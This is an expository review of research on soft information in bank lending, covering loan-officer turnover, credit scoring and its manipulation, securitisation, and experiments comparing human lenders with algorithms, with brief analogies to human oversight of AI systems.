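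Petersen and Rajan found that distant borrowers no longer had to be the safest ones, and that lenders' losses did not rise to match. This fits their conjecture about information technology, which had given lenders far more records to consult. The number of firms on file at Dun & Bradstreet, a credit-information company, grew by 6.3 percent a year over their sample period, more than two and a half times as fast as the economy. Distance therefore does less harm if good records replace some of what the lender would have learned in person, though they do not replace all of it. Using surveys from 1993, 1998 and 2003, Brevoort, Holmes and Wolken stress the persistent role of location in *Distance Still Matters* (2010).

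### When the loan officer leaves

If soft information stays with the person who gathered it, a bank should lose some of it whenever that person is away, even if its files remain. Drexler and Schoar (2014) tested this in *Do Relationships Matter?* by following borrowers whose loan officers went on leave for reasons unrelated to the borrowers. These borrowers got fewer new loans from the bank and were more likely to apply to other banks and to miss payments or default. In an earlier draft, *Does Soft Information Matters?* (2011), the probability of a missed payment or delinquency rose by 15 percent.

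The losses were smaller when the bank could expect the absence, as with maternity leave, and when the officer had an incentive to pass information on. So officers could have passed on at least some of the missing knowledge, but lacked the time or a reason to do it. This is encouraging for organisations that depend on such knowledge, though it doesn't show how much a good handover can save.

The size of the loss probably depends on how much the bank has on file. *Do Relationships Matter?*, a World Bank blog post about the research, points out that very small businesses often keep no formal record of their cash flow or investments, which leaves more of the relevant knowledge with the loan officer. Evidence from Brazil in Norden, Van Doornik and Wang's *Labor Turnover, Information Production, and Bank Risk* (2025) suggests that high staff turnover impairs a bank's information production, increases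 its risk and lowers its performance, with stronger effects when the turnover is among loan officers and when experience is lost.

When a branch of the Indian bank changed managers but kept the same number of layers, Skrastins and Vig found no measurable change in lending, late payment or returns. This is only an apparent counterexample, because they studied first-time borrowers, with whom the departing manager had no relationship to lose. The bank also held managers responsible for defaults for up to three years after they moved, which gave them some reason to leave their loans in good order.

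### Which losses the studies can tell apart

Of the four points of loss described earlier, the one with the clearest evidence is information that never enters the record. That evidence comes from research on absent loan officers, where the bank still had its files and rules and only the officer was missing. But an absent officer also stops calling borrowers who are behind on their payments, so not every extra default is evidence that the bank had lost knowledge.

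In the Argentine files, information reached the decision-maker but had little effect. One possible reason is that officers, who knew from the start who would decide, investigated less carefully when a file was going to a distant manager. Grades varied about as much in these files as in the others, so the officers were not giving every firm the same marks, but varied grades can still be poorly researched. Another possible reason is that the grades were just as accurate, but a manager who had never worked with the officer could not tell what they meant.

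Some separate evidence suggests that officers investigate less when they have less authority. Liberti and Mian cite an earlier study by Liberti that found that loan officers with more formal authority put more effort into collecting soft information about large corporate borrowers. The Indian results fit this explanation, but they fit equally well if junior managers knew as much as before and a superior overruled them. Skrastins and Vig observed the loans but not what the managers knew, and they do not try to decide between the theories.

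A bank could separate the two explanations by choosing the approver at random after the loan officer had filed the grades. The officer's effort could not then depend on who would decide, so if distant managers still gave the grades less weight, the cause would have to be how the managers read or trusted them. An organisation could run the same test with people who review an AI system's outputs, by choosing at random who will act on their assessments after the assessments are written.

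## What is lost when judgment is turned into a score

Hardening produced the grades in the Argentine files. It usually takes four steps, and each loses different information. A bank chooses the categories, an officer grades the borrower on each one, a formula combines the grades, and a cut-off turns the total into a decision.

### From an interview to a yes or no

The bank chooses the categories on its scoring form before anyone has met the borrower. Suppose a loan officer learns on a visit that the bookkeeper who has kept a small firm solvent for years is about to retire. If the form has no place for this fact, the score leaves it out. More careful grading and better weights can't recover it, because the formula uses only the answers to the questions on the form. The bank can add a question, but banks usually estimate the weights from past loans, so the new question is of little use until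 many borrowers have answered it and then repaid or defaulted.

Grading removes the differences between cases that fit the same description. *Managers Versus Machines* (Harding and Vasconcelos, 2022) describes a large US bank that grades how a firm's management responded to hard times. A B means that the managers warned the bank and cooperated but did not act decisively. The bank's definition adds that their minimal action "might also have exacerbated the problem or possibly proved successful". The person who chose the grade may know which happened, but a reader who sees only the B does not.

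The formula then hides which grades produced the total. Imagine a bank that grades cash flow, management and market position from 1 to 7 and weights them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A firm with strong cash flow but poor managers, graded 6, 2 and 5, scores 3.0 + 0.6 + 1.0 = 4.6. A firm with weak cash flow but excellent managers, graded 3, 7 and 5, also scores 1.5 + 2.1 + 1.0 = 4.6. A loan officer would probably offer the two firms different loans and worry about different things afterwards.

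If the cut-off is 4.5, both firms pass, and so does a firm that scores 6.8. A firm that scores 4.4 fails, though its score may differ from those of the first two by less than two honest graders might differ in scoring the same firm.

Liberti and Petersen compare hardening soft information to converting an analog signal into a digital one. The digital signal takes less bandwidth because it carries less information. In a randomised trial they cite, credit committees spent less time on each file once they had credit scores.

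### What the credit agencies kept in their offices

American credit agencies of the nineteenth century sold the same information as written reports and as ratings. The Mercantile Agency, founded in 1841, and its competitors collected reports from merchants, lawyers and bankers in each town. The reports mixed facts and rumours about a firm with remarks on its owner's personality and family. The agencies turned these reports into two ratings, one for roughly what the merchant was worth and one for his ability and willingness to repay, and printed them in quarterly books. A seller could then give credit to a distant customer he had never met.

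Subscribers could pay extra to read the detailed reports at the agency's office. Historical research by Carruthers and Cohen, which Liberti and Petersen cite, found that these reports predicted business failures better than the published ratings. The agency used the same local informants for both, so better sources are unlikely to explain the difference.

The gap probably overstates how much information was lost just by turning reports into ratings. The agencies had a commercial reason to leave information out of the books, since subscribers could easily share printed ratings with people who had not paid. A visitor to the office may also have read more recent news than a quarterly book could contain. The agencies kept the reports behind the ratings, so a merchant with a lot at stake could still consult them.

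### How people respond to a score

We have assumed so far that the person filling in the form is trying to describe the borrower accurately. That is less certain when the score affects the person's own career or pay.

*Hardening Soft Information* (Filomeni, Udell and Zazzaro, 2016) examines a large European bank whose officers answered a set questionnaire about each firm. The bank converted the answers into points. An officer who knew something the questionnaire did not cover could propose an override, with written reasons, to a rating unit at headquarters. Officers in branches further from headquarters were more likely to raise a firm's rating through the questionnaire and less likely to propose an override. Filomeni and colleagues suggest that these officers inflated their answers instead of proposing overrides because headquarters would review an override but would not adjust the answers.

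The managers who approved the loans may have allowed for this. When two firms had the same final rating, the one whose loan officer worked further from the approving office received less credit. But distance does not always discourage written notes. Filomeni and colleagues cite a study of a large US bank by Agarwal and Hauswald, in which distant officers wrote more detailed notes if they had real authority over the loan.

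A bank could try to prevent such distortion by accepting only hard information. Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2013), in *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information*, studied consumer loans at a European bank that did so. Its software used data such as income, debts and account history to rate applicants from 1 (the best) to 24, and rejected anyone rated worse than a cut-off. Loan officers could not override a rejection, but they entered the data themselves and could change it and request a new rating. Their bonuses depended on loan volume, not on defaults.

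On 4 May 2009, for example, an officer entered an application for a €4,000 loan from a customer with €23,000 of debts and a monthly income of €1,900. The rating was 12, one step worse than the cut-off of 11. The officer changed the income to €1,950 and the debts to €10,000, and the application passed. The officer then raised the debts to €19,000, saw the application fail again, changed them back to €10,000 and made the loan.

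Officers made an average of 1.83 scoring attempts per application across 242,011 applications. The number jumped for applications that had just missed the cut-off, and when the bank tightened the cut-off from 14 to 11, the jump moved to the new cut-off. Some of the repeat attempts must have been honest corrections. If all of them had been, one would not expect more attempts to predict more defaults, but an increase of one standard deviation in the number of attempts went with a default rate 10 to 15 percent higher, after controls for the loan, the customer and the officer. Defaults were also more common when the attempts followed each other quickly.

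In its published version, *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2020) estimates that the volume incentives cut the bank's return on equity by 1.5 percentage points. The bank's official systems kept only the last scoring attempt. A manager who looked up the €4,000 loan would have found a borrower with €10,000 of debts and a passing grade. The debt figure looked like hard information, but the manager would have needed to know who had typed it and why to understand what it meant.

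Liberti and Petersen argue that a transparent rule works only if falsifying the inputs costs more than a better result is worth. A carmaker is unlikely to close a factory just to improve its credit rating, but a bank assembling mortgages into a security can easily swap some of them to raise the share of the security that gets the top rating. They suggest this may be one reason highly rated mortgage securities did so much worse than corporate bonds in the 2008 crisis.

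#### Officers paid for volume

Officers can also stop acting on what they know, without altering the data. Agarwal and Ben-David (2014) conclude in *Loan Prospecting and the Loss of Soft Information* that this happened in the pay experiment mentioned earlier. In 2005 a large US bank cut the fixed salaries of about half of its small-business loan officers in New England to 80 percent of their previous level. It added a bonus based on the amount they lent, the number of loans and the speed of their decisions. The bank chose the officers according to which of two old personnel systems held their records. This selection was not random, but the two groups' applications and loans were similar the year before.

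The bank wanted the officers to find new customers, but they brought in no more applications than before. They did make about 31 percent more loans, and the loans were 15 percent larger. The approved borrowers looked as good on paper as earlier ones, yet defaults rose by 24 percent. In approval decisions, the weight on outside credit scores nearly doubled. The weight on the officers' own risk ratings fell by 67 percent, although that estimate is imprecise.

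Agarwal and Ben-David could not directly observe what the officers overlooked, and larger loans explain part of the increase in defaults. Officers on the new scheme lent 17 percent of approved applicants more than they had asked for, compared with about 3.5 percent in the control group. As a safeguard, officers lost the bonus if reviewers found fault with more than 5 percent of their approvals. But a reviewer who reads the file afterwards has little chance of noticing a doubt that the officer never wrote down. The bank ended the scheme in early 2006, after its risk managers noticed the defaults.

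### Scores that depended on unrecorded work

The strongest effect of a score may be that people stop gathering other information. Much of the evidence comes from American mortgages before 2008, when lenders sold most of their subprime loans to investors, a practice called securitisation. As a rule of thumb, many investors wanted borrowers to score at least 620 on FICO, a widely used measure of credit history.

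A borrower with a credit score of 621 is hardly any safer than one with 619. Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues (2007), in *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?*, used this to test whether lenders checked borrowers less carefully when they could sell the loans more easily. Their data covered more than a million home loans from 2001 to 2006. Among loans with little documentation of income or assets, investors held more than twice as many just above 620 as just below it. The loans just above 620 defaulted more often within two years, even though their borrowers had slightly better scores. The difference was roughly half a percentage point to a point, or 10 to 25 percent of the average default rate of 5 percent.

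Loans with full documentation had a similar cut-off at 600, but Keys and colleagues found no significant difference in defaults around it. This fits their explanation, because a lender who already has proof of income and assets has less to discover. The gap at 620 shrank when New Jersey and Georgia passed strict laws against predatory lending, and returned after the laws were revoked.

Bubb and Kaufman, in *Securitization and Moral Hazard*, dispute the explanation. They argue that lenders adopted the cut-off because they were following guidelines on which applicants to examine more closely, issued by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages. If lenders look harder at everyone below 620, the borrowers who pass will default less often, even if nobody plans to sell the loans. In the journal version, they add that lenders changed their screening at such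 cut-offs even where the chance of selling the loan stayed the same.

In *Lender Screening and the Role of Securitization*, Keys, Seru and Vig (2012) later compared loans that lenders had sold with loans that banks had kept. They again concluded that securitisation had affected the screening of subprime borrowers with little documentation. The two sides disagree about the lenders' motive, but both accept that lenders looked less carefully at people just above a cutoff score, and this is what matters for hardening.

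A credit score can become less accurate when lenders stop interviewing applicants. Suppose 100 applicants have identical scores, but an interview would reveal that 20 of them are about to lose their jobs. If given loans, half of those 20 would default, compared with 5 percent of the other 80. A lender who interviews everyone lends only to the 80, and a statistician who studies the results concludes that people with this score default 5 percent of the time. If the lender then stops interviewing and lends to all 100, the default rate is (80 × 0.05 + 20 × 0.5)/100 = 14 percent, even though the applicants and their scores are the same. The 5 percent prediction had been accurate only because the interviews screened out the riskier applicants, and the statistician's data did not include what the interviews revealed.

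In *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*, Rajan, Seru and Vig (2009) found this pattern in subprime mortgages. In 1997, FICO scores and the size of the loan relative to the home's value explained 3 percent of the variation in interest rates. By 2006 they explained almost 50 percent, which suggests that lenders were using less other information to set rates. Rajan and colleagues fitted a default model to loans from 1997 to 2000, when lenders sold fewer of them, and applied it to later loans. It predicted too few defaults, and the shortfall grew as securitisation spread.

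The errors were largest for borrowers with low scores and small down payments, the people a lender would have learned the most about from an interview. They were smaller for borrowers with full documentation. When Rajan and colleagues tested a model on loans with little documentation from 1999 and 2000, before securitisation had spread so far, the average error was about zero. They found that falling house prices explained only roughly half of the later error. In November 2007 the rating agency Standard & Poor's raised its predicted defaults on loans without documentation by about 60 percent.

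An organisation that replaces human reviewers with an automated score could make the same mistake. If it tests the score while people are still catching problems by other means, the results may look better than they will once those people are gone. This is an inference from mortgages, but it could apply to any score in an AI pipeline, including a reward model.

### How much software can recover

Some of what banks call soft information may already be in the record. At the bank that Harding and Vasconcelos studied, a scorecard gave each commercial borrower a preliminary rating from 1 to 15, which a manager reviewed before setting the final rating. Managers often changed the preliminary rating. Of the loans the scorecard rated 9, they moved 4,437 by one or two steps and left 7,671 unchanged.

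Harding and Vasconcelos trained several machine-learning models on 37,449 such ratings from 2010 to 2018. The best model, which combined the votes of 500 decision trees, matched just under 96 percent of the managers' final ratings. Always guessing the most common rating would have matched 24 percent. Even without the scorecard's rating as an input, the model matched almost 95 percent. They conclude that the bank could rate loans faster and more cheaply without the managers, with very similar results.

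Removing the qualitative grades, such as those for management quality, and categories such as the firm's industry lowered accuracy by a surprisingly small 0.6 points. Harding and Vasconcelos suggest that the financial figures may already reflect the same qualities in complicated ways. If well-run firms have recognisably different accounts, grades for management quality may add little to a model that already uses those accounts.

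This is good evidence that managers' adjustments were predictable, but weaker evidence that software can replace what they know. Someone who knew the firm had to grade its management from A to F before the model could use that knowledge. The model also learned to copy the managers, and the study did not test whether their ratings predicted default, because only 359 defaults occurred. The average firm appears in the data more than eight times, so a model may do well partly by recognising firms it has seen before. Managers also became easier to predict, with accuracy rising from 91 percent for 2010 to 96 percent for 2018, perhaps because they used less private information over time.

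Language models can extract information from text that nobody has graded. *Writing Quality and Soft Information in the GenAI Age* (Cong, Guo and colleagues, 2024; working paper revised January 2026) tested this on Prosper, an American website where individuals lent money to strangers. Borrowers supplied standard credit data and described in their own words why they wanted the loan. Lenders funded 19,484 of the 231,144 requests from April 2007 to October 2008, and 35 percent of the funded borrowers defaulted.

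Cong and colleagues trained a model that used BERT, an early language model, to read the descriptions alongside the credit data. Its accuracy score was roughly the chance that it would rank a borrower who repaid above one who defaulted, so guessing would score 50 percent. The best model without the text scored 74.1 percent, and the model with the text scored 75.0 percent. That 0.9-point improvement raised a simulated lender's return from 14.4 to 23.9 percent. The descriptions contained useful information that was missing from the credit data, and software could use it without anyone choosing categories first.

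### When ChatGPT writes the application

That information was useful partly because borrowers wrote differently from one another. Cong and colleagues next tested what would happen if every borrower had help with writing. They had a version of ChatGPT rewrite the old descriptions to make the reason for the loan compelling and the borrower sound trustworthy. American adults who read both versions without knowing which was which rated the rewrites 2.3 points higher for quality on a ten-point scale. Their willingness to lend was also about 1.5 points higher for the rewrites.

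The rewrites had far fewer spelling mistakes and resembled each other more. Borrowers with good credit had originally written in more varied ways than those with poor credit, and the rewriting narrowed that difference. Cong and colleagues then simulated a lender that chose loans to maximise its return:

| Descriptions and lender's model | Accuracy | Return | False approvals | False rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
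| Original text | 75.0% | 23.9% | 6.78% | 21.68% |
| Rewritten text, model unchanged | 74.2% | 14.5% | 15.09% | 18.94% |
| Rewritten text, model retrained on rewrites | 75.0% | 20.6% | 12.19% | 19.87% |

Cong and colleagues count the loans that the model expected borrowers to repay but that ended in default, and divide by the number of "positive" cases, which seems to mean approved loans. If so, the share of approved loans that defaulted more than doubled, rising by 8.31 percentage points, when borrowers used ChatGPT and the lender did not adapt. The lender's return was almost the same as if it had ignored the text.

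Retraining the model on rewritten descriptions recovered part of the loss. Cong and colleagues attribute this to greater reliance on hard information, whose share of the model's weight rose from 84 to 88 percent. The rewritten descriptions probably also kept some of their value, since the retrained model still beat the best model that had no text. The two models differ in design, however, so the comparison is not exact.

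Retraining did not help every simulated lender. Cong and colleagues also modelled one that imitated the choices of Prosper's actual lenders instead of maximising its return. It earned 6.2 percent with the original text, 5.2 percent when borrowers used ChatGPT, and 2.1 percent after retraining. Its false approvals rose from 16 to 20 to 24 percent across the same three conditions.

These results all come from a simulation on listings from 2007 and 2008. No borrower in the data used ChatGPT, many of the loans came due during a financial crisis, and Prosper has since stopped using written descriptions. The simulated lenders also could not ask a follow-up question or meet the borrower, as a loan officer can. But Cong and colleagues do give a reason to expect widespread use of ChatGPT. Rewriting a description costs almost nothing, and in the simulation it raised nearly every borrower's chance of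 a loan, however many others did it.

The same thing could happen to the reasons overseers write for their decisions about AI systems. If reviewers use a language model to polish their notes, a careful reviewer's doubts and a careless reviewer's guesses may sound alike. The lending simulation makes this plausible, but it did not test reviewers' notes.

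## Whether loan officers improve on automated credit decisions

Discarding a loan officer's knowledge hurts a bank only if the officer would have used it well. One large American car lender began to automate its decisions in 2013 and randomly assigned each application to a person or a computer program. The people did worse than the program.

### Underwriters against an equation

*Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) compares human underwriters with a computer program at a lender that buys its loans from more than 4,000 car dealerships. An underwriter there assesses each applicant, sets the terms and bids for the loan against other lenders. The program did all of this without an underwriter. Each of about two million applications had an equal chance of going to an underwriter or to the program, and together they led to 140,000 loans.

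The program's loans earned 10.2 percent more profit than the underwriters' loans, with a return of about 29.1 percent on what the lender paid for them, compared with 26.4 percent. The program charged 0.44 percentage points more interest, but its borrowers still defaulted less often, by 1.6 percentage points, or 6.8 percent. Many of the loans were still running, so Jansen and colleagues estimated part of the profit. The profit gap was almost the same among the 19,000 loans whose full term had passed, which required no estimates.

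Here, human judgment was least useful in difficult cases, though people often expect the opposite. On simple, low-risk loans, the underwriters and the program performed about equally. As loans became riskier and harder to predict, the underwriters' results declined while the program's stayed fairly stable. The program's advantage was about 4.2 percentage points of profit for borrowers with both a low credit score and high debts relative to their income, compared with 1.8 points for everyone else.

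Part of the gap looks like an agency problem. For high-risk borrowers, the lender restricted loans above 125 percent of the car's value and charged more for exceptions. Underwriters who wanted to win auctions therefore had a reason to look for risky borrowers just below that limit, where they could still bid cheaply. Their loans at the limit did go to riskier borrowers at lower interest rates. The program's loans there had a default rate about 8 points lower after three years, and its profit advantage grew to 7.5 points.

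The lender's rules may explain another part. In an appendix, Jansen and colleagues describe how underwriters used a guideline to sort borrowers into risk tiers, and everyone in a tier got the same interest rate. The program put each borrower's characteristics into a regression equation, which could distinguish between borrowers in the same tier. The experiment cannot show how the underwriters would have done without their cruder categories. The underwriters also didn't know the borrowers and worked with them through a dealer, so they had little chance to gain the knowledge that relationship lending depends on.

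Many car lenders still employ underwriters. Khoei (2026), in *When Models Fail*, proposes that they protect a lender against model risk, the danger that conditions change in a way the model's training data did not include. An experiment that compares average results over a few years is not well suited to testing this, because the benefit would appear mainly after a shock.

### What officers do with the numbers

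*Assessing Human Information Processing in Lending Decisions* (Liu 2020) looked more closely at why people process hard information badly. It covers more than 30,000 small-business loans that a Chinese lender made between 2011 and 2015. The lender assigned applicants to loan officers at random and charged them all about the same interest rate, so an officer who approved a loan mainly had to choose its size. Officers saw 70 recorded facts about each borrower, all of which Liu also had. Officers could also look at photographs of the business and phone the borrower, relatives or coworkers, which they did in about half of the cases.

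Liu trained a model made of many small decision trees to predict repayment from the recorded facts. Liu then reassigned the loan sizes that officers had granted in a given month, giving the largest loan to the borrower the model rated safest. Suppose officers had lent 20,000, 50,000 and 90,000 yuan to three borrowers, with the 90,000 going to the riskiest. The new rule would give that borrower 20,000 and the safest one 90,000, and total lending would stay the same.

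In a simulation on loans the model had not seen, this raised profit from 15.6 to 21.5 percent of the amount lent. When Liu used an ordinary linear regression instead of decision trees, profit was only 13.5 percent, less than the officers achieved, even though a regression had beaten the car lender's underwriters. One possible reason is that Liu's officers could make phone calls and did not have to sort borrowers into tiers.

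The officers used too few facts and combined them too simply. Liu split the categories into separate yes-or-no variables, which gave 205 variables in total. The model used 147 of them, while individual officers used between 25 and 56. Adding up the separate effects of the variables each officer used reproduced 83 to 92 percent of the variation in the choices that officers based on recorded facts. The same method reproduced only 66 percent of the variation in the model's predictions, because the model also used combinations of variables. For example, a borrower's education might matter in one industry but not in another, and a person who considers education and industry separately would miss that.

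Officers also overreacted to alarming figures. Liu counted a borrower as having one if any accounting figure, such as the change in cash flow, was among the worst 5 percent. Of the borrowers who defaulted, 28.1 percent had such a figure, compared with 15.8 percent of those who did not default. But officers gave borrowers with alarming figures smaller loans than the model's ranking justified. More experienced officers were, if anything, more prone to overreact.

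#### The part of the decision that the record does not explain

To find the officers' soft information, Liu trained a second set of models, one for each officer, to imitate that officer's loan sizes using only the recorded facts. The remainder is

soft information = actual loan size − loan size the imitation predicts.

When an officer lent more than the model imitating that officer predicted, the loan tended to be more profitable. At least some of the difference between officers' decisions and the models' predictions therefore reflected useful knowledge, though some also reflected mood and chance. Officers whose decisions differed more from their models' predictions also had fewer defaults and higher profits.

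The alarming figures that misled officers also prompted them to investigate. Officers spent 13 percent more time on applications with such a figure, and for these applications the remainder varied 40 percent more and predicted repayment better. Liu explains this with a small model. Suppose an officer would give a cash-flow figure a weight of 0.8 if they knew it was reliable and 0.2 if they knew it was noisy. If the figure is 0.1 above average, their estimate of the borrower would be 0.08 or 0.02, a difference hardly worth a phone call to resolve. If the figure is 2 below average, the estimate would be −1.6 or −0.4, and the call could change the decision. Hiding alarming figures from officers might therefore help them judge the numbers better but make them investigate less well.

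In an appendix, Liu tried to combine the officers' strengths with the model's by training the model on loans from the officers who were best at finding soft information. The resulting model gave more weight to recorded facts that tended to accompany what those officers had discovered, and as a result it made better decisions than either the officers or the original model. This is an example of complementarity, in which a person and an AI system together decide better than either does alone. All of these gains come from simulations on loans that officers had already approved, and the lender never put the model's rule into practice.

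### Lenders who could adjust the model

A lender can use a model and let a person adjust the model's recommendations. In *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) ran an experiment on this with 428 lenders. The lenders were suppliers that offered trade credit, meaning they let their customers pay later. All subscribed to a service whose neural network recommended a credit limit for each customer.

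In November 2018 the service gave about half of the lenders, chosen at random, a slider to raise or lower the recommended limit. It told them to use the slider for their "expertise and private information". The other lenders saw only the recommendation but were not strictly bound by it. Before the experiment, the credit that lenders in both groups gave differed from the recommendation by about 50 percent on average, although many companies restricted such departures or required a manager's approval. The experiment therefore compares lenders who had more discretion with lenders who had less, and has no group in which the model alone determined the credit given.

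Lenders with the slider moved about 18 percentage points further from the recommendations. They shifted credit from some customers to others, through many small cuts and fewer, larger increases, without lending more in total. Over the next two months, their customers' late payments fell by 13 percent more than in the other group. The customers' scores at an outside credit bureau also improved by two or three points more on a 100-point scale.

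These gains came only from private firms with no public financial statements and no account on Facebook, Twitter or LinkedIn, about which outsiders could learn very little. For public companies, and for private firms that used social media, the lenders with more discretion did no better. Costello and colleagues conclude that models now use alternative sources of information, and that people improve on them only when those sources are missing along with the financial statements.

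The suppliers recorded some of what they knew in comments about their customers. One customer had promised, "Rest assured, we will eventually pay you guys", because the supplier had offered generous terms from the start. A supplier who had dealt with that customer could judge how far to trust the promise. Lenders adjusted the model most for newer customers, although they might be expected to know more about older ones. They told the researchers that they investigate new customers thoroughly, when the model has few past transactions to learn from.

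Discretion made credit risk worse among customers with many competing suppliers. The lenders may have deliberately accepted some late payments in exchange for sales, since orders rose by 68 percent more for lenders with the slider than for the others. Costello and colleagues could measure orders only for each lender as a whole, so they cannot show that the extra orders came from the customers who received easier credit. If the orders did come from those customers, judging lenders only by late payments would mean treating a sensible business decision as an error.

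The experiment was short, and Costello and colleagues did not register their customer groups in advance, which makes it easier to find a pattern by chance. They later used an algorithm to find the groups in which the slider had the largest effect on how far lenders departed from the model. These were private firms with little or no social media and at least four suppliers. The search did not measure the results of those departures, so it does not independently confirm where they helped.

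Costello and colleagues cite earlier studies of discretion that disagree. Degryse, Liberti, Mosk and Ongena found that loan officers' discretion helps predict defaults even after accounting for public information. Puri, Rocholl and Steffen found that loans approved through discretion performed no differently from other loans. The second result suggests that the officers had no special insight, unless a strict rule would have rejected those borrowers as too risky. In that case, the officers were useful because they picked out the ones who would repay as well as everybody else.

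### Officers who decide after an AI system

*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) studied a Chinese online lender that had tried three ways of making credit decisions. Loan officers made the decisions from 2016 to 2020, and an AI system made them from 2021 to mid-2023. The regulator's limit on interest rates then prevented the system from charging weaker borrowers enough to cover their risk, and the system rejected so many applicants that the company struggled to grow. The company hired new officers and gave them the final say.

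The AI system uses more than 20,000 variables, including credit records and personal spending, to recommend approval or rejection, an amount, an interest rate and a term. An officer then decides after an online meeting of about 30 minutes with the applicant and the employee who handled the application. For the 18,490 loans in the study, all approved in 2024, officers lent 162,000 yuan on average, compared with the 127,000 the system recommended. They also set a lower interest rate, 14.5 percent instead of 18.2, and a term about eight months longer.

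Chen and colleagues measured an officer's contribution as

100 × (profit on the officer's terms − estimated profit on the AI system's terms) / amount lent.

In an example from Chen and colleagues, the system recommended a limit of 100,000 yuan at 15.8 percent interest, and the officer approved 200,000 at 13.8 percent. The borrower drew 100,000 yuan, and the company earned 5,933. They assume that the borrower would have drawn half as much under the system's limit, for a profit of 3,491 yuan. The officer's contribution is the difference of 2,442 yuan, or 2.44 percent of the amount lent. The officer's decision earned more despite the lower interest rate because the loan was twice as large.

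The officers' average contribution was −0.5 percent, but the median was 0.02 percent, and they improved on the system's terms for 52 percent of loans. A minority of large losses pulled the average down. Even after Chen and colleagues capped the most extreme 1 percent at each end, the worst result was −27 percent and the best was 11 percent. This imbalance is to be expected when officers make larger loans, because repayment brings in some extra interest, while a default may lose much of the extra principal.

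The average does not show whether the company was right to bring officers back. For 61 percent of approved loans, the officer had overridden the system's recommendation to reject. Chen and colleagues calculated the system's profit on these loans from the terms it suggested anyway, although following its advice would have meant making no loan. The average approved loan earned about 13,150 yuan before operating costs, so the company may have gained from lending to people the system would have rejected. The overrides earned less than the other loans, but the study does not report how much.

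#### When officers did better or worse

Officers had to write down reasons for their decisions, which let Chen and colleagues see some of the soft information the officers used. One officer noted that a borrower's son was willing to help pay the interest, and another noted that a borrower with a pending lawsuit was the plaintiff. The table shows how the officer's contribution, as a percentage of the amount lent, differed when a particular circumstance was present.

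| Circumstance | Share of loans | Difference in contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Officer notes support from the borrower's family | 8% | +0.86 |
| Officer explains a lawsuit | 8% | +0.60 |
| Officer writes a long comment | 27% | +0.52 |
| Officer notes the borrower's place in a supply chain | 2% | +0.51 |
| A client or acquaintance referred the borrower | 34% | +0.22 |
| Officer and borrower come from the same province | 5% | −1.05 |
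| Officer's rate is no higher than the one the sales employee proposed | 17% | −0.93 |
| Officer is behind the usual number of approvals for the day | 55% | −0.70 |
| Last working hour on Friday | 3% | −0.63 |
| Borrower has loans elsewhere | 38% | −1.39 |
| Officer has little recent experience of the industry | 22% | −0.68 |
| Half hour before dinner | 8% | −0.37 |
| Busiest hours of the day | 26% | −0.24 |

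Officers helped when they had learned something specific about a borrower, particularly when they overrode a rejection. An explained lawsuit was associated with a gain of 1.07 when officers overrode a rejection, but made no clear difference when the system had also recommended approval. Officers did harm when they had a personal tie to the borrower or a target to meet. The company increased the pressure to meet targets by showing every officer's approvals in real time on a large screen.

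The most important influence is harder to identify. In their introduction, Chen and colleagues attribute 10 percent of the explained variation to soft information, 14 percent to agency problems and 38 percent to cognitive constraints such as complexity and fatigue. Their results table gives 9, 18 and 33 percent. Either way, the statistical model explains only about 3 percent of the differences in officers' contributions, so most of what makes a decision good or bad remains unknown.

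Whether the borrower had loans elsewhere accounts for 30 of the 33 points attributed to cognitive constraints. Chen and colleagues treat having other loans as a sign of a complicated case. It may just mean that the borrower is more likely to default, and a default costs more when the officer has lent more than the system advised. The evidence on fatigue is weaker still. When Chen and colleagues considered all the circumstances together, the effects of the busiest hours and of the half hour before dinner were too small to distinguish from chance.

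#### A new way of judging officers

On 1 July 2024 the company began to give the default rate on an officer's recent loans the same weight in evaluations as the number of loans approved. Until then it had no formal policy, and officers who approved more loans were likely to get larger bonuses.

After the change, the gain associated with family support rose from 0.41 to 1.34. The loss on borrowers from the officer's own province shrank from 1.58 to 0.40, no longer clearly different from zero. This fits the idea that officers used their knowledge better when they had to answer for defaults. But the loss on borrowers with other loans doubled to about 2, and the loss when officers were behind on approvals nearly doubled to 1. The busiest hours, which had made no difference before, were now associated with a loss of 0.65. Chen and colleagues suggest that paying attention to quality takes more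 mental effort, so a heavy workload does more harm.

The company changed the policy for everyone at once, so there is no comparison group, and anything else that changed in mid-2024 could have contributed. The study also leaves out loans that had not yet matured, which probably removed more of the later loans, and the later loans that remain may be unusual.

#### What the profit estimates assume

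In comments on *The Value of Man in AI + Man* prepared for a conference, Liu raises a more basic objection. Chen and colleagues cannot observe what would have happened on the AI system's terms, so they assume that the same borrowers would have defaulted. Suppose the system would have lent someone 100,000 yuan, which they could have repaid, but an officer lends them 200,000 and they default. The larger loan caused the default, but the calculation assumes that the borrower would have defaulted on the smaller one too. This hides some of the worst decisions an officer can make. The assumption could also err in the other direction, because the system's higher interest rates might have pushed some borrowers into default.

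The data also contain only loans that officers approved. The study therefore omits cases where an officer learned in the meeting that an applicant was lying and refused a loan the system had recommended, as well as cases where an officer wrongly turned away a good borrower. Liu expects this gap to exaggerate the benefit of soft information, because officers approve risky applicants mainly when they have heard something favourable. The harm from agency problems might be understated, since the officers who rejected more applicants were probably less lenient. Liu suggests that the company count the applications that the system approved and officers refused. If they are under 5 percent, the problem is minor, but at 20 or 30 percent the comparisons would need much more caution.

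### Why the results differ

A simple example can reproduce most of this disagreement. Suppose a loan earns 15 if the borrower repays and loses 60 if the borrower defaults, so the lender breaks even when 80 percent repay. A model has rejected 100 applicants, 70 of whom would repay. An officer interviews all of them and approves 80 percent of those who would repay and 30 percent of those who would not.

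| Situation | Approved, would repay | Approved, would default | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer as described | 56 | 9 | 300 |
| Officer learns nothing and approves 60 at random | 42 | 18 | −450 |
| Officer has a bonus for volume and approves 60 percent of those who would default | 56 | 18 | −240 |
| A better model leaves only 50 good applicants among the 100 it rejects | 40 | 15 | −300 |

The officer in the last row is just as perceptive as the one in the first, but the overrides lose money because the model has already found many of the good applicants. If the company improved its model and an officer kept approving the same proportion of each group, the officer would go from helping to hurting.

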